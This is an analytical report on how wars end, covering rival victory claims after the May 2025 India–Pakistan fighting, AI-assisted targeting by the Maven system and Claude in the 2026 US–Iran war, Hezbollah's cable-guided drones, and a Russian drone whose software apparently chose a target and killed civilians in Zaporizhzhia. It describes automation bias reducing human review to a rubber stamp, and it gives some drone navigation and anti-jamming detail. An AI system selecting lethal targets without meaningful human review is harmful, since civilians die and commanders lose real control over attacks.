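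The roles were reversed for the air bases. Pakistan claimed to have caused major damage at 15 Indian bases, but satellite images show no clear sign of it, and India acknowledged only limited damage at four sites. The images do show damage from India's strikes on Pakistani bases. In December 2025, Dar said that Pakistan had intercepted 79 of 80 Indian drones and that the last had damaged a military installation and injured personnel. He was admitting to one hit, which is much less than the images show, but Hindustan Times' *One year of Operation Sindoor* treats his statement as an admission that India had crippled Pakistan's installation at Nur Khan. India's air chief has claimed that India destroyed 12 or 13 Pakistani aircraft, some of them on the ground. Pakistan denies this, and although Indian missiles struck large hangars, Clary found no clear evidence of aircraft inside.

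India also took until June 2026 to publish the names of six military personnel killed in Operation Sindoor, according to The Week's *Indian soldiers killed in action during Operation Sindoor* (2026).

Indian officials have given two accounts of the unanswered call on 10 May. In 2025 they said the Indian DGMO was busy in meetings. In August 2026, Chauhan said India had kept Pakistan waiting on purpose, "because we wanted the victory to be more decisive" (India TV's *'Pakistan wanted a ceasefire, India kept it waiting'*). He said India launched further waves of strikes at 10 am and 1 pm (ABP Live's *'India Kept Pakistan Waiting'*). He also said that India had always planned to deliver the last blow, and that he approved the strike on Sargodha after Pakistan had asked to talk (Hindustan Times' *‘Once the Pakistanis picked up the phone…’*, 2026).

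Chauhan's version makes India look stronger, so it deserves some suspicion. If it is true, India kept fighting for about six hours after learning that Pakistan wanted to stop, on a morning when Pakistan had just hinted at its nuclear weapons. Pakistan might easily have concluded that India did not want a ceasefire.

The governments also disagree about who ended the war. Trump said that the United States had mediated, and later that he had used trade as an inducement. Rubio announced that the two sides would hold talks on a broad range of issues at a neutral site. India denied all of this, and Chauhan still denies that Washington had any role. Clary concludes that it had a major one. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by BASIC, a security research group, also identifies the United States as the main outside facilitator and says that the two militaries were in direct contact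 as well.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Rubio apparently told India's foreign minister that Pakistan was ready to stop, and the minister replied that any proposal had to come through the military hotline. Since 1972, India has insisted on settling disputes with Pakistan without outsiders. The hotline call let India say truthfully that a Pakistani general had asked for the ceasefire, and Pakistan could still credit Trump.

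### How a public decides who won

In *Failing to Win* (2006), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney examined why public verdicts on wars often differ from the military results. They distinguish two ways of judging. In "score-keeping", people compare what each side gained with what it set out to achieve. In "match-fixing", their verdict depends on things that have little to do with the result, such as what they expected beforehand, a few dramatic events, and pressure from leaders and the media. By the end of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, for example, Israel's army had crossed the Suez Canal and surrounded an Egyptian army. Egyptians celebrated anyway, because their early success had been a surprise, and many Israelis felt they had lost.

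In May 2025, Pakistan's supporters could point to wrecked French-made jets on the first night of fighting, and India's to cratered runways on the last. The best evidence on each side was real, so supporters could claim victory just by giving more weight to the event that favoured them.

Leaders can also plan a military operation to produce such evidence. Chauhan recalled in ETV Bharat's *'Soch Ke Bahar Ho'* (2026) that Modi told his commanders at a meeting on 29 April that "we should have evidence of whatever we do". Sushant Singh writes in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor* that the commanders at first planned to use drones, loitering munitions and guided artillery. Modi wanted something "big", so the defence minister added Bahawalpur, which only the air force could reach. According to an Indian naval attaché, political leaders also forbade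 attacks on military targets, which would have left Pakistan's air defences intact. Chauhan disputes that the pilots were restricted in this way. If Singh is right, the demand for an impressive strike led to India's most embarrassing losses.

Austin Carson, another political scientist, studied the opposite strategy in *Secret Wars* (2018). He argues that rivals sometimes hide their own actions, and even help to hide each other's, because an attack that becomes public creates pressure to respond. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. The US government knew but kept quiet, partly because angry voters might have demanded a wider war. Pakistan denied its drone attacks on 7 and 8 May, but this kind of secrecy needs both sides to keep quiet, and India announced the attacks at once and retaliated. The denial hid the attacks only from Pakistan's own public, and some members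 of the Pakistani elite complained privately that their government should already have hit back.

Pakistan boasted of shooting down Indian jets, but India's silence about its losses may have given Indians less reason to demand revenge for them. This is hard to test because India escalated anyway for other reasons.

### The missile trade of 1962

The best-known case of a private concession behind a public win is the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 the American attorney general, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months, but that the Soviets must never reveal that this was part of a deal. The next day Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba. The only concession he received in public was an American promise not to invade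 the island. When Moscow tried to put the trade in writing, Robert Kennedy handed the letter back. The United States removed the Jupiters by the following April.

The secrecy let President Kennedy defend the settlement at home and to his NATO allies. Audience costs would have made an open trade much harder. The secrecy hurt Khrushchev, who could not tell anyone what he had won. Both sides could still check compliance, because missiles and launch sites are large enough to photograph from the air. A similar trade involving drone software would be much harder to make, because compliance would be harder to check.

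The trade also shows the harm such secrecy can do later. For a generation, American officials who studied the crisis learned from a false account. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser and one of about nine Americans who knew of the trade, conceded in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that the secrecy had misled colleagues, allies and successors into thinking that standing firm had been enough.

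Nobody has shown that India and Pakistan made a similar bargain. Clary considers it possible that India's denial of the talks Rubio announced was agreed in advance. The United States did something like this in 1968, when it signed an apology to North Korea to free the crew of a captured ship, the *Pueblo*, and repudiated it at the same time. Rubio may instead have overstated a vague Indian reply. Either way, each government had a public victory to announce, as both sides in the 2026 Iran war later did.

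### Whether two victories make peace easier

BASIC argues that past crises between India and Pakistan ended partly because each was confident that the other would not force it to choose between humiliating defeat and nuclear war. Two claims of victory can support this confidence, since neither leader has to admit defeat to stop fighting. In Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026), Chauhan himself says that Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its strikes had worked. The timing supports him. Munir seems to have agreed to pursue a ceasefire before his staff could have assessed what their missiles had hit, which suggests that it was enough for Pakistan to have visibly struck back.

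On 7 May, Pakistan could already say that it had shot down Indian jets, and India that it had punished terrorists. But Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this would not deter another attack, and they fought on. By 10 May, however, India had hit Pakistan's air bases and the United States was pressing both sides to stop. Both governments now had other reasons to want a ceasefire, and being able to claim victory probably made it easier to accept.

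In Fearon's model, the same claims that help end one crisis can prevent a settlement in the next if the people making the decisions come to believe them. In the earlier private-information example, A insisted on at least 0.65 and B would concede at most 0.6. Suppose that stopping with a claim of victory is worth an extra 0.05 to each leader at home. A will now accept 0.6 and B will concede 0.65, so they can settle. But if both governments come to believe their own claims, then in the next crisis A may raise its estimate of its chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.8, and B may lower its estimate of A's chance from 0.5 to 0.45. Even with the political bonus, A then needs 0.65 again and B will concede only 0.6, so they cannot settle.

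Some evidence suggests that the armed forces are less deceived than the public. Chauhan admitted tactical mistakes within a month, and Clary expects each side's setbacks to shape what it buys. The more worrying lesson that an Indian planner could draw is that heavy strikes on air bases reliably produce a ceasefire. Chauhan has stressed that Pakistan telephoned within about eight hours, when India had not carried out half of its plans, because it realised that it would only lose "faster" and "further". If Pakistan stopped mainly because of American pressure, or because it believed it had evened the score, the same strikes might fail next time. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz, 2026) also treats the differences between the two national accounts as important for what may come next.

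The two sides also cannot both deliver the last blow. In May 2025 the confusion helped end the fighting, because each government could believe or pretend that it had done enough. If Pakistan's generals also aim to strike last, and know from Chauhan's lectures that India will keep striking after they ask to talk, they have less reason to call early.

Neither government has softened its account since. Modi said on 12 May 2025 that India had only paused its operations. In September, Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, claimed victory at the United Nations, and an Indian diplomat mocked the claim, citing Pakistan's burnt-out hangars. In August 2026, India's military leaders appeared in a documentary that called their mission a complete success. Pakistan's military called the documentary "cinematic perjury" and promised a "disproportionate response" to any new attack, according to Pakistan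 Link's *India’s Quest for Narrative Dominance over 2025 Conflict Finds No Takers* (2026).

Both countries have also been arming. Pakistan raised its defence budget by about 20% in June 2025 and two months later announced a new army command for conventional missiles, which had done little visible damage in May. India announced Sudarshan Chakra, a plan for a national shield against air and missile attack. An Indian company has developed the Sheshnaag-150, a one-way attack drone intended for the army and air force, which has a range of about 1,000 km and can fly in swarms. In 2025, India had to send crewed aircraft against Bahawalpur because its drones could not reach the city. With a drone of that range, a future Indian government could order the same strike with less to lose, because it would not risk a pilot.

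## The 2026 war with Iran: AI targeting and a contested truce

The ceasefire between India and Pakistan survived its first violations, but the United States and Iran were attacking each other again by July 2026, after agreeing to stop fighting in April and signing a memorandum to end their war in June. The American military had used AI to find and rank targets, so the war offers some evidence about whether software that speeds up an attack also affects how the fighting ends.

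### Nine months of war and talks

Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The United States and Qatar mediated a ceasefire, which held for eight months. On 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group backed by Iran, began firing on Israel on 2 March.

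Pakistan mediated a two-week truce that began on 8 April. Talks in Islamabad failed four days later, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports. President Trump extended the truce indefinitely on 21 April, though American and Iranian forces still clashed in and around the strait. On 17 June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding, and the United States suspended the blockade the next day.

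The memorandum held for three weeks at most. On 29 June, *US and Iran pause strikes but disagree over next steps on talks* (Gambrell and Boak, 2026) was already reporting a pause in renewed fighting. The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships and the two sides exchanged strikes. Two days later, Trump agreed to Iran's request for more talks but said he had told Tehran "in no uncertain terms" that the ceasefire was over, according to *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (CNA, 2026). The blockade resumed on 13 July.

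By late August, American strategy had shifted from air strikes to economic pressure, according to Gulf News' *Iran war enters sixth month as Donald Trump's goals keep shifting* (2026). The Russian magazine Expert relays an NBC report that the United States and Iran still regularly exchanged limited strikes in October and November, and that the Trump administration deliberately avoided publicising them.

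On 1 December, Trump told reporters, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer," and Iranian officials said they had plans to break the blockade, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Three days later, Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said the strait would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were met in full. The two countries therefore had no ceasefire as of early December 2026, although the spring's large air campaign had not resumed.

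### What the Maven system does

The Maven Smart System is targeting software built by Palantir, an American defence contractor. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, it grew out of Project Maven, a nearly decade-old Pentagon programme best known for provoking walkouts at Google in 2018.

Maven first combines data from many sources. In Iran, these included radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Each source is incomplete by itself. For example, a signal may reveal that an air defence radar is switched on but give only a rough position, while a photograph may show a truck but not its cargo. If both point to the same place at the same time, an analyst can be much more confident that the truck is part of an air defence battery.

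The system then proposes targets. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder also cites a Guardian report that Maven recommends a weapon for each target, based on stocks and past results against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be legal. Maven is a decision-support system, because a person still decides whether to attack.

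Palantir's software also contains Claude, the language model that Payne tested in his nuclear crisis games. There is fairly good evidence that the military used Claude in this war, but Claude's role is less clear. Sources told Bloomberg that Claude was central to Maven, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as one part of a much larger system. Both could be right if staff relied on Claude to search and summarise what other software had found. The Washington Post's description of ranked targets and coordinates applies to the whole system, so it doesn't show that a language model picked the targets.

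The military was using Claude during the war despite a Pentagon ban on Anthropic, the company that makes it. Anthropic had insisted that nobody use its technology for fully autonomous targeting. Tech Brew reported that the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and that Anthropic sued. According to Responsible Statecraft, the military kept using Claude because it was central to the targeting system.

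Most of what outsiders know about Maven's use in Iran comes from unnamed officials quoted in newspapers. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on material about the system that the government and its contractors have released. A contractor's material is reasonable evidence of what its software is designed to do, but weaker evidence of how well the software performs under pressure.

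### A thousand targets in a day

The strike counts are official figures. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported hitting 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Vision of Humanity. On 8 April, the day the truce began, the White House also reported more than 13,000 targets hit in the first 38 days, including more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. It had an obvious interest in making the campaign look successful.

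CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The software probably explains only part of the increase. Hitting a thousand targets in a day also requires enough aircraft and missiles, and in the two months before the war the United States had assembled its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The pace fell after the first day, with the other 12,000 or so targets averaging about 325 a day.

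A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer than that because several teams can work at once. With 20 teams, each would have had almost half an hour per target. Planners could also have chosen and reviewed headquarters, factories and other fixed sites weeks before the war. Officers probably had the least time for checking later on, when the software found something that could move, such as a missile launcher, and they had to decide before it drove away.

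One source told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations", as quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. If so, staff lost much of the time they had to notice mistakes. Tech Brew reports that some experts think human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. This is a reasonable worry because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, especially when the software supplies the target, the weapon and the legal argument together. All three may come from the same faulty data, so an officer who doubts one may not be able to use the others to check it.

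The White House claimed that every target was a legitimate military one. The New York Times and other media reported the destruction of civilian facilities, and critics blamed excessive reliance on AI, according to the Arms Control Association. The damage alone can't show why a civilian building was hit. The cause could be an old map, a faulty match by the software, a careless officer or a missile that went off course. To identify it, investigators would need a record of what Maven proposed, what data it used, who approved the strike and how long they spent reviewing it.

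### How the fighting stopped in April

The American government gave its public several different accounts of how close the war was to ending. On 6 March, Trump said he would accept only "unconditional surrender". Three days later he called the war "very complete, pretty much". On 24 March he said it was won, although Iran was still firing missiles and the strait was still closed.

On 1 April, Trump announced that Iran had just asked for a ceasefire. Iran's foreign ministry called this "false and baseless". The Financial Times then reported that the White House had pushed Pakistan to arrange a temporary truce. As in the dispute over who phoned whom in May 2025, neither government wanted its public to think it had asked first.

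Trump then threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges. On 7 April he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight", but before his deadline that evening he accepted Pakistan's proposal for two weeks of talks. Iran had rejected a 45-day plan and offered a ten-point plan of its own, but it also accepted Pakistan's proposal.

No reporting on these negotiations suggests that either government consulted AI about whether to stop fighting. The governments bargained over the strait, sanctions, uranium and Lebanon, and the known participants were politicians, diplomats and Pakistan's army chief.

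Maven may still have had an indirect effect by speeding up the strikes and so bringing forward the damage that made a truce attractive to Iran. But most of the first day's shock had worn off long before Iran agreed to stop, and reopening the strait, Trump's main demand by April, was something the strikes never achieved. A staff that finds targets slowly can run short of them, which may lead leaders to ask what more bombing would achieve. A fast targeting system may remove that reason to pause by constantly refilling the list. The available evidence suggests that Maven sped up the attacks, but not that it influenced the decision to end them.

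### The memorandum of June

According to Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026), a senior American official read the memorandum aloud to reporters on 17 June. In the memorandum's first article, the two countries "and their allies in the current war" declare the "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts, including in Lebanon". They also promise not to start another war against each other.

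i24NEWS's *US releases 14-point US-Iran MoU for the first time* summarises most of the other terms. The United States would lift its blockade within 30 days. Iran would use its "best efforts" to give merchant ships free passage for 60 days, without charging tolls, and would finish clearing mines within 30. Both would negotiate a final deal within 60 days. In the meantime, Iran would leave its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region. A joint mechanism would monitor compliance.

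Washington also promised a reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion, an end to all sanctions on a schedule still to be agreed, and access to Iran's frozen funds. Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons and accepted that its enriched uranium would, at a minimum, be diluted on Iranian soil under international supervision. The two sides left how much uranium Iran could enrich in future to the final deal.

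American officials described the financial terms more cautiously than the text of the deal did. Two days before the text's release, a senior official said in a briefing that any money would be "tied to performance" and that there were no side deals (Turan, 2026, *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz*). Under the text, the United States would let Iran export oil as soon as both sides had signed and would make the frozen funds "fully available", though by procedures still to be negotiated. Iranians who read it could therefore expect oil sales at once and billions to follow, even though Americans who heard only the briefing would have expected Iran to act first.

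Accounts differ on when the memorandum was signed. The official at the briefing said that Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament had already signed. Two days later, Trump signed during a dinner in France and Pezeshkian signed electronically, according to Shafaq News' *US, Iran sign remote memorandum to end war*. The first signing may have been a preliminary one by the negotiators.

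Under the terms, each side kept what it could not easily get back. The United States would struggle to recover money once Iran had spent it, and Iran would need time to enrich diluted uranium again. In the June briefing, an American official said the United States had released "$0" of the frozen funds, and in November Iran still insisted on keeping its enriched uranium in the country. The concessions they did make were easy to undo. The United States restored its blockade 25 days after suspending it, and Iran needed only a few attacks to frighten ships away again. This caution protected both governments from being cheated, but it also meant neither lost much by going back to war.

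### Rival claims of victory

Iran declared victory as soon as the April truce was announced. It said it had forced the United States to accept its ten-point plan, which included an end to all sanctions and the withdrawal of American forces from every base in the region. Trump had called the plan only a "workable basis on which to negotiate", and the next day he said Iran would enrich no uranium. Iran also published several versions of the plan, and the Persian and English texts differed.

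In May 2025, India and Pakistan could each claim victory without needing anything more from the other. In the Iran war, each government's version of victory required the other to do something it had not agreed to. Americans expected an open strait and no enrichment, and Iranians expected an end to sanctions and the departure of American troops. When these things didn't happen, each public had reason to think the enemy had broken its word.

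The evidence contradicts some claims by both sides. On 9 March, Trump said that Iran's military had been destroyed, but Iranian attacks continued for months. The Washington Post found from satellite images that Iran had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American bases, and NBC reported that the damage was far worse than the public knew. Iran claimed to have won American withdrawal from the region, but according to Expert, 20 American warships, including two aircraft carriers, were off its coast on 1 December.

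Trump had said that the bombing in the previous war, in June 2025, "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but in February 2026 he told Congress that Iran had restarted it and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. American intelligence had concluded that Iran would need until 2035 to build such missiles, which gave less support for urgent action than his speech suggested.

In November, Trump told Fox News that he had achieved "the ultimate regime change" by removing two sets of Iranian leaders, according to Arab News' *Qatari delegation visits Tehran for talks, Iranian official says*. But Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him as supreme leader, and the Islamic Republic remained in power. Trump also accused Iran of breaking the memorandum within a day of signing it.

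His claims about the blockade are better supported. Central Command said in November that it had kept Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil. The Wall Street Journal found that about $1 billion worth had got through, which is a small share if the two figures cover similar periods. The White House also says that shipping lanes through the strait are safe, but the shipping analysts Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near it from 1 to 27 November. On 4 December, Rezaei said that Trump lacked "the courage to admit defeat", according to another edition of CBS News' *Live Updates*.

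Claiming victory had not helped either government end the war. PBS News' *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (2026) reported in August that there was still no way out in sight, although Trump had repeatedly said that the war was won or a deal nearly done. The claims may have made concessions harder to defend, because a president who says he has already won can't easily explain to voters why he is offering Iran $300 billion for reconstruction.

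### Iranian attacks during the truce

The truce was in trouble from its first morning. Kuwait reported 28 Iranian drone attacks from 8 am on 8 April, and the United Arab Emirates reported 35. Trump had announced the truce at least five hours earlier, so most of these attacks must have been launched after the announcement.

Iranian state television said that Iran's attacks on the Gulf states were retaliation for the bombing of Iranian oil facilities. A refinery on Iran's Lavan Island had caught fire that morning after a strike, which Israel denied carrying out. Iran attacked although nobody had publicly established who had hit the refinery. This attribution problem concerned an air strike rather than a weapon that had acted by itself.

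Iran had also organised its forces to fight in a decentralised way, and some units may have been slow to receive or accept the order to stop. State television read out a statement in Mojtaba Khamenei's name telling them to cease fire for the time being. Such a broadcast can reach a missile crew that has lost radio contact with headquarters, but it would not stop an autonomous drone.

Later in the truce, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel after Israeli air strikes on the suburbs of Beirut. Iranian officials called this deliberate retaliation and threatened more. On 7 May, American and Iranian forces exchanged fire near the strait, and each said it was responding to the other. By the time Trump declared the truce over in July, the two sides were trading a flurry of strikes, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Says US Agrees To Further Talks With Iran*. In all these cases, the fear was that Iran's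 leaders, or America's, would order another attack. Cheap drones made it easier for Iran to attack several countries at once, but its leaders decided whether to attack.

Autonomy matters more in the strait. On 4 December, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that three tankers travelling without permission had hit mines and caught fire. CBS News notes that Iran rarely offers evidence for such claims, and independent maritime agencies had not confirmed this one. Unlike a missile or drone, a mine would have needed no order that day. By blaming mines, Iran can frighten shipowners without admitting to a new attack.

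### Israel and a deal it did not sign

Israel had fought the war beside the United States, but the June memorandum was an agreement between Washington and Tehran. The two governments had already disagreed in April about whether the truce covered Lebanon. Pakistan's prime minister announced that it did, but Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it did not. Within hours, Israel carried out about 100 air strikes there in ten minutes. Iran then halted traffic through the strait again.

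The memorandum's first article named Lebanon, as Iran had wanted in April. Hours after the signing, Israeli drones struck southern Lebanon, killing one person and wounding several others, according to Common Dreams (2026). Israeli officials told Reuters that their troops would stay in the area. Iran's foreign ministry warned that the agreement would be "nullified" unless Israel withdrew and stopped its attacks, and said it was America's job to make Israel comply. Trump called the matter "a little dispute over Lebanon".

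The United States could order its own aircraft and drones to stop. It had also promised that Israel's would stop, although Israel had not signed and did not intend to leave. Iran could easily check compliance because the strikes were reported the same day, but it doubted that Washington would put enough pressure on Israel.

Later events suggest that American pressure can work. In early December, the Associated Press reported that Netanyahu had been a "step away" from ordering new attacks on Iran but held back after failing to win American support. His office called the report "total fake news", though Netanyahu has openly argued for a return to war. If the report is right, Washington could have restrained Israel more firmly in June. But on 4 December, Trump said new Israeli strikes on Iran would "make sense" once Israel had formed a new government.

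Netanyahu may also have had domestic reasons to fight. His opponents said a major new round of fighting could let him form an emergency government and delay his expected removal from office. An American promise of peace therefore depended partly on Israeli coalition politics, which Iran could not influence.

### Hezbollah's drones in southern Lebanon

Israel and Lebanon agreed to a separate ceasefire on 16 April. It left Israeli troops in a zone reaching up to 10 km into southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah kept attacking them with drones. By 12 May, the group had published videos of more than 45 drone attacks, 28 of them carried out since the ceasefire, according to the Reuters report *Evolving drone war in southern Lebanon clouds Iran peace prospects* in The Straits Times.

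The attacks also became deadlier. In the videos from before the ceasefire, the drones hit fixed positions and vehicles, and Israel reported no deaths. Afterwards, Hezbollah began aiming at groups of soldiers. Israel reported the deaths of three soldiers and a contractor, and its Army Radio said the drones had injured as many as 40 troops.

None of this required autonomous weapons, because a pilot steers the drones using live video from their cameras. A basic one costs less than $400 and is made of parts sold online. One video shows a drone that Hezbollah had fitted with a Russian anti-tank warhead it already owned. The drone trails a fibre-optic cable about 10 km long that carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming has no effect.

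Armies often cite jamming as a reason for autonomy. Hezbollah avoided jamming by controlling its drones through a cable, which kept a person in control until impact. Its pilots could have broken off an attack at any time, and its commanders could have stopped the campaign by telling them not to launch. Hezbollah also publicized its attacks, so it was clear who was responsible.

Hezbollah's reasons were political. It had not accepted the situation that the ceasefire left in place, and drones were an inexpensive way to show this. The group's head of media relations, Youssef el-Zein, said that continued Israeli casualties could force a withdrawal more effectively than the negotiations between Lebanon and Israel, which Hezbollah opposed. He called the Israeli troops in the south "an opportunity, and not a threat".

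But the drones' low cost did make the ceasefire harder to keep. A group with little money can launch them nearly every day, and its pilots can stay several kilometres away. A 10 km cable also spans the full depth of the Israeli zone, so the 2 km separation that worked in the wars Fortna studied would be far too narrow here.

Israel had no good way to stop the drones once they were launched. An interception system its air force tested in April failed, and in May a defence official said the army would put up nets while engineers developed something better. Two Israeli officials said the best defence was to strike the crews who operated the drones. Israel did so during the ceasefire and published videos of at least one attack. Each side could therefore describe its attacks as a response to the other's. An effective way to stop the drones in flight might have helped the ceasefire more than a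 ban on autonomy.

The videos may exaggerate the military threat. William Goodhind, an analyst of war imagery, told Reuters that clips of burning vehicles make good propaganda but do not necessarily have much effect on the battlefield. Hezbollah also chose which attacks to publish, so the count of 28 shows that it kept attacking, but not how many drones it launched or how often they missed. Israel's military reported explosive drones almost daily.

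### What Iran wants guaranteed

In November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araqchi, said he wanted "an agreement that would ensure there was no further war" and proof that Washington was serious, according to The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). Iran had talked with mediators about confidence-building measures, practical steps that lower the risk of misreading the other side. Trump replied that Iran wanted a deal, but not one he could accept.

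Iran had good reason to ask, because the United States had mediated the ceasefire of June 2025 and then attacked it eight months later, in the middle of negotiations. In Fearon's terms, this is a commitment problem. If Iran reopens the strait and gives up its uranium, it will have less to threaten with, and a future American or Israeli government may see a better chance to strike. The United States has a similar worry, since Iran could spend the released funds on missiles and Hezbollah.

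Maven probably makes this problem somewhat worse for Iran. The satellites and software keep running during a truce, so American staff can update their list of targets while diplomats negotiate. If American forces can then hit a thousand targets on the first day of a new attack, Iran will lose much of its ability to respond before it understands what is happening. The Washington Post's source said that the system had reduced Iran's ability to counterstrike. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, a first-strike advantage of 0.2 ruled out every settlement but one.

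Araqchi's reported demands do not mention targeting software, however, and Iran would gain little from a promise to switch it off. Inspectors could not confirm that the United States had deleted a list of coordinates, and an analyst could rebuild it later. Iran could monitor aircraft carriers, bombers and missile batteries much more easily. The memorandum barred Washington from sending more forces during the talks and required it to withdraw those near Iran within 30 days of a final deal. With fewer weapons in range, American commanders could attack fewer of the targets on Maven's list at short notice.

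## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026: a drone without a radio link

Hezbollah's pilots could call off an attack until the last second because a cable connected them to their drones. The drones that Russia launched at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had neither a cable nor a radio link. One killed three civilians, and Ukrainian investigators believe its software chose what to hit.

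### The attack on the petrol station

On the evening of the strike, the regional administration reported that a Russian drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station, killing two people and wounding nine, including an eight-year-old boy. Its statement, carried in RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), did not mention AI.

On 24 August, The New York Times published an investigation that drew on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators. According to the summary in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian operators had launched about six small fixed-wing drones, none of which transmitted a radio signal, towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One drone's software selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental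 Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded against the wall, close to people sheltering there. The explosion killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student who died in hospital.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kg of explosive and has a range of 30 to 60 km, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони* (2026).

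Ukrainians had some warning. On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who was advising the defence minister, announced that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian site (UNIAN's *Плохой знак* (2026)). He had seen this setup only on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, and believed that Russia was using the V2U to train its targeting software. By 3 July he was saying that Russia had begun to use the new Molniya on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. He also warned residents that drone detectors would no longer protect them. Many detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, and these drones sent none.

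### What investigators found in the wreckage

The missing antennas show that nobody was steering the drones by radio, but not that software picked the target. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone can also fly a preset route and crash at the end of it.

Investigators also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that sells from $249 and can analyse video in flight, though a drone might carry one only for navigation. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its own but says it does not sell the product in Russia.

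The strongest evidence for autonomous targeting came from the computer's memory. The Russians had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian specialists could examine the terrain images and code it held. They said the code showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

Most of this evidence comes from other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the reporters saw two that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and that their article did not show the wreck of the one that killed three people. Because that drone missed, where it exploded is weak evidence of its intended target. Ukrainian specialists also interpreted the code, and their government has an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. In *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), the Russian tabloid Life.ru had praised the Molniya without an antenna as immune to Ukrainian jamming,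 but it was repeating Beskrestnov's announcement, so it is not independent confirmation.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS in Washington, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, she said it would be the first if the findings were confirmed, and that qualification seems right.

Ukraine may have killed people with autonomous drones before this strike. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten of them killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the target area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

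### Full or partial autonomy

The reports differ on how much the operators decided at Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software then chooses an object there. In that case, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose only which part of it to hit, much as some cruise missiles compare their camera view with a stored picture at the end of their flight. Hindustan Times writes that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target, which means it might have attacked any propane tank it came across.

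Either version can meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, as long as the user did not choose the specific object. But if the first version is right, people had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software had only a narrow choice.

This dispute hardly matters for a ceasefire, because nobody could have recalled the drone in either case. The same would be true if it had carried no AI and followed a preset route.

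### How such a drone navigates and selects a target

Most drones find their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. For a drone with optical navigation, the crew loads a route and pictures of the ground along it before launch. In flight, the drone compares its camera images with these pictures and corrects its course when they do not match. Beskrestnov explained in Novyny.LIVE's *Російські дрони зі ШІ самі знаходять цілі* (2026) that it can use landmarks by day and follow the lights along main roads at night. Some of these drones fly only 20 to 40 metres above the ground, where radar has trouble finding them.

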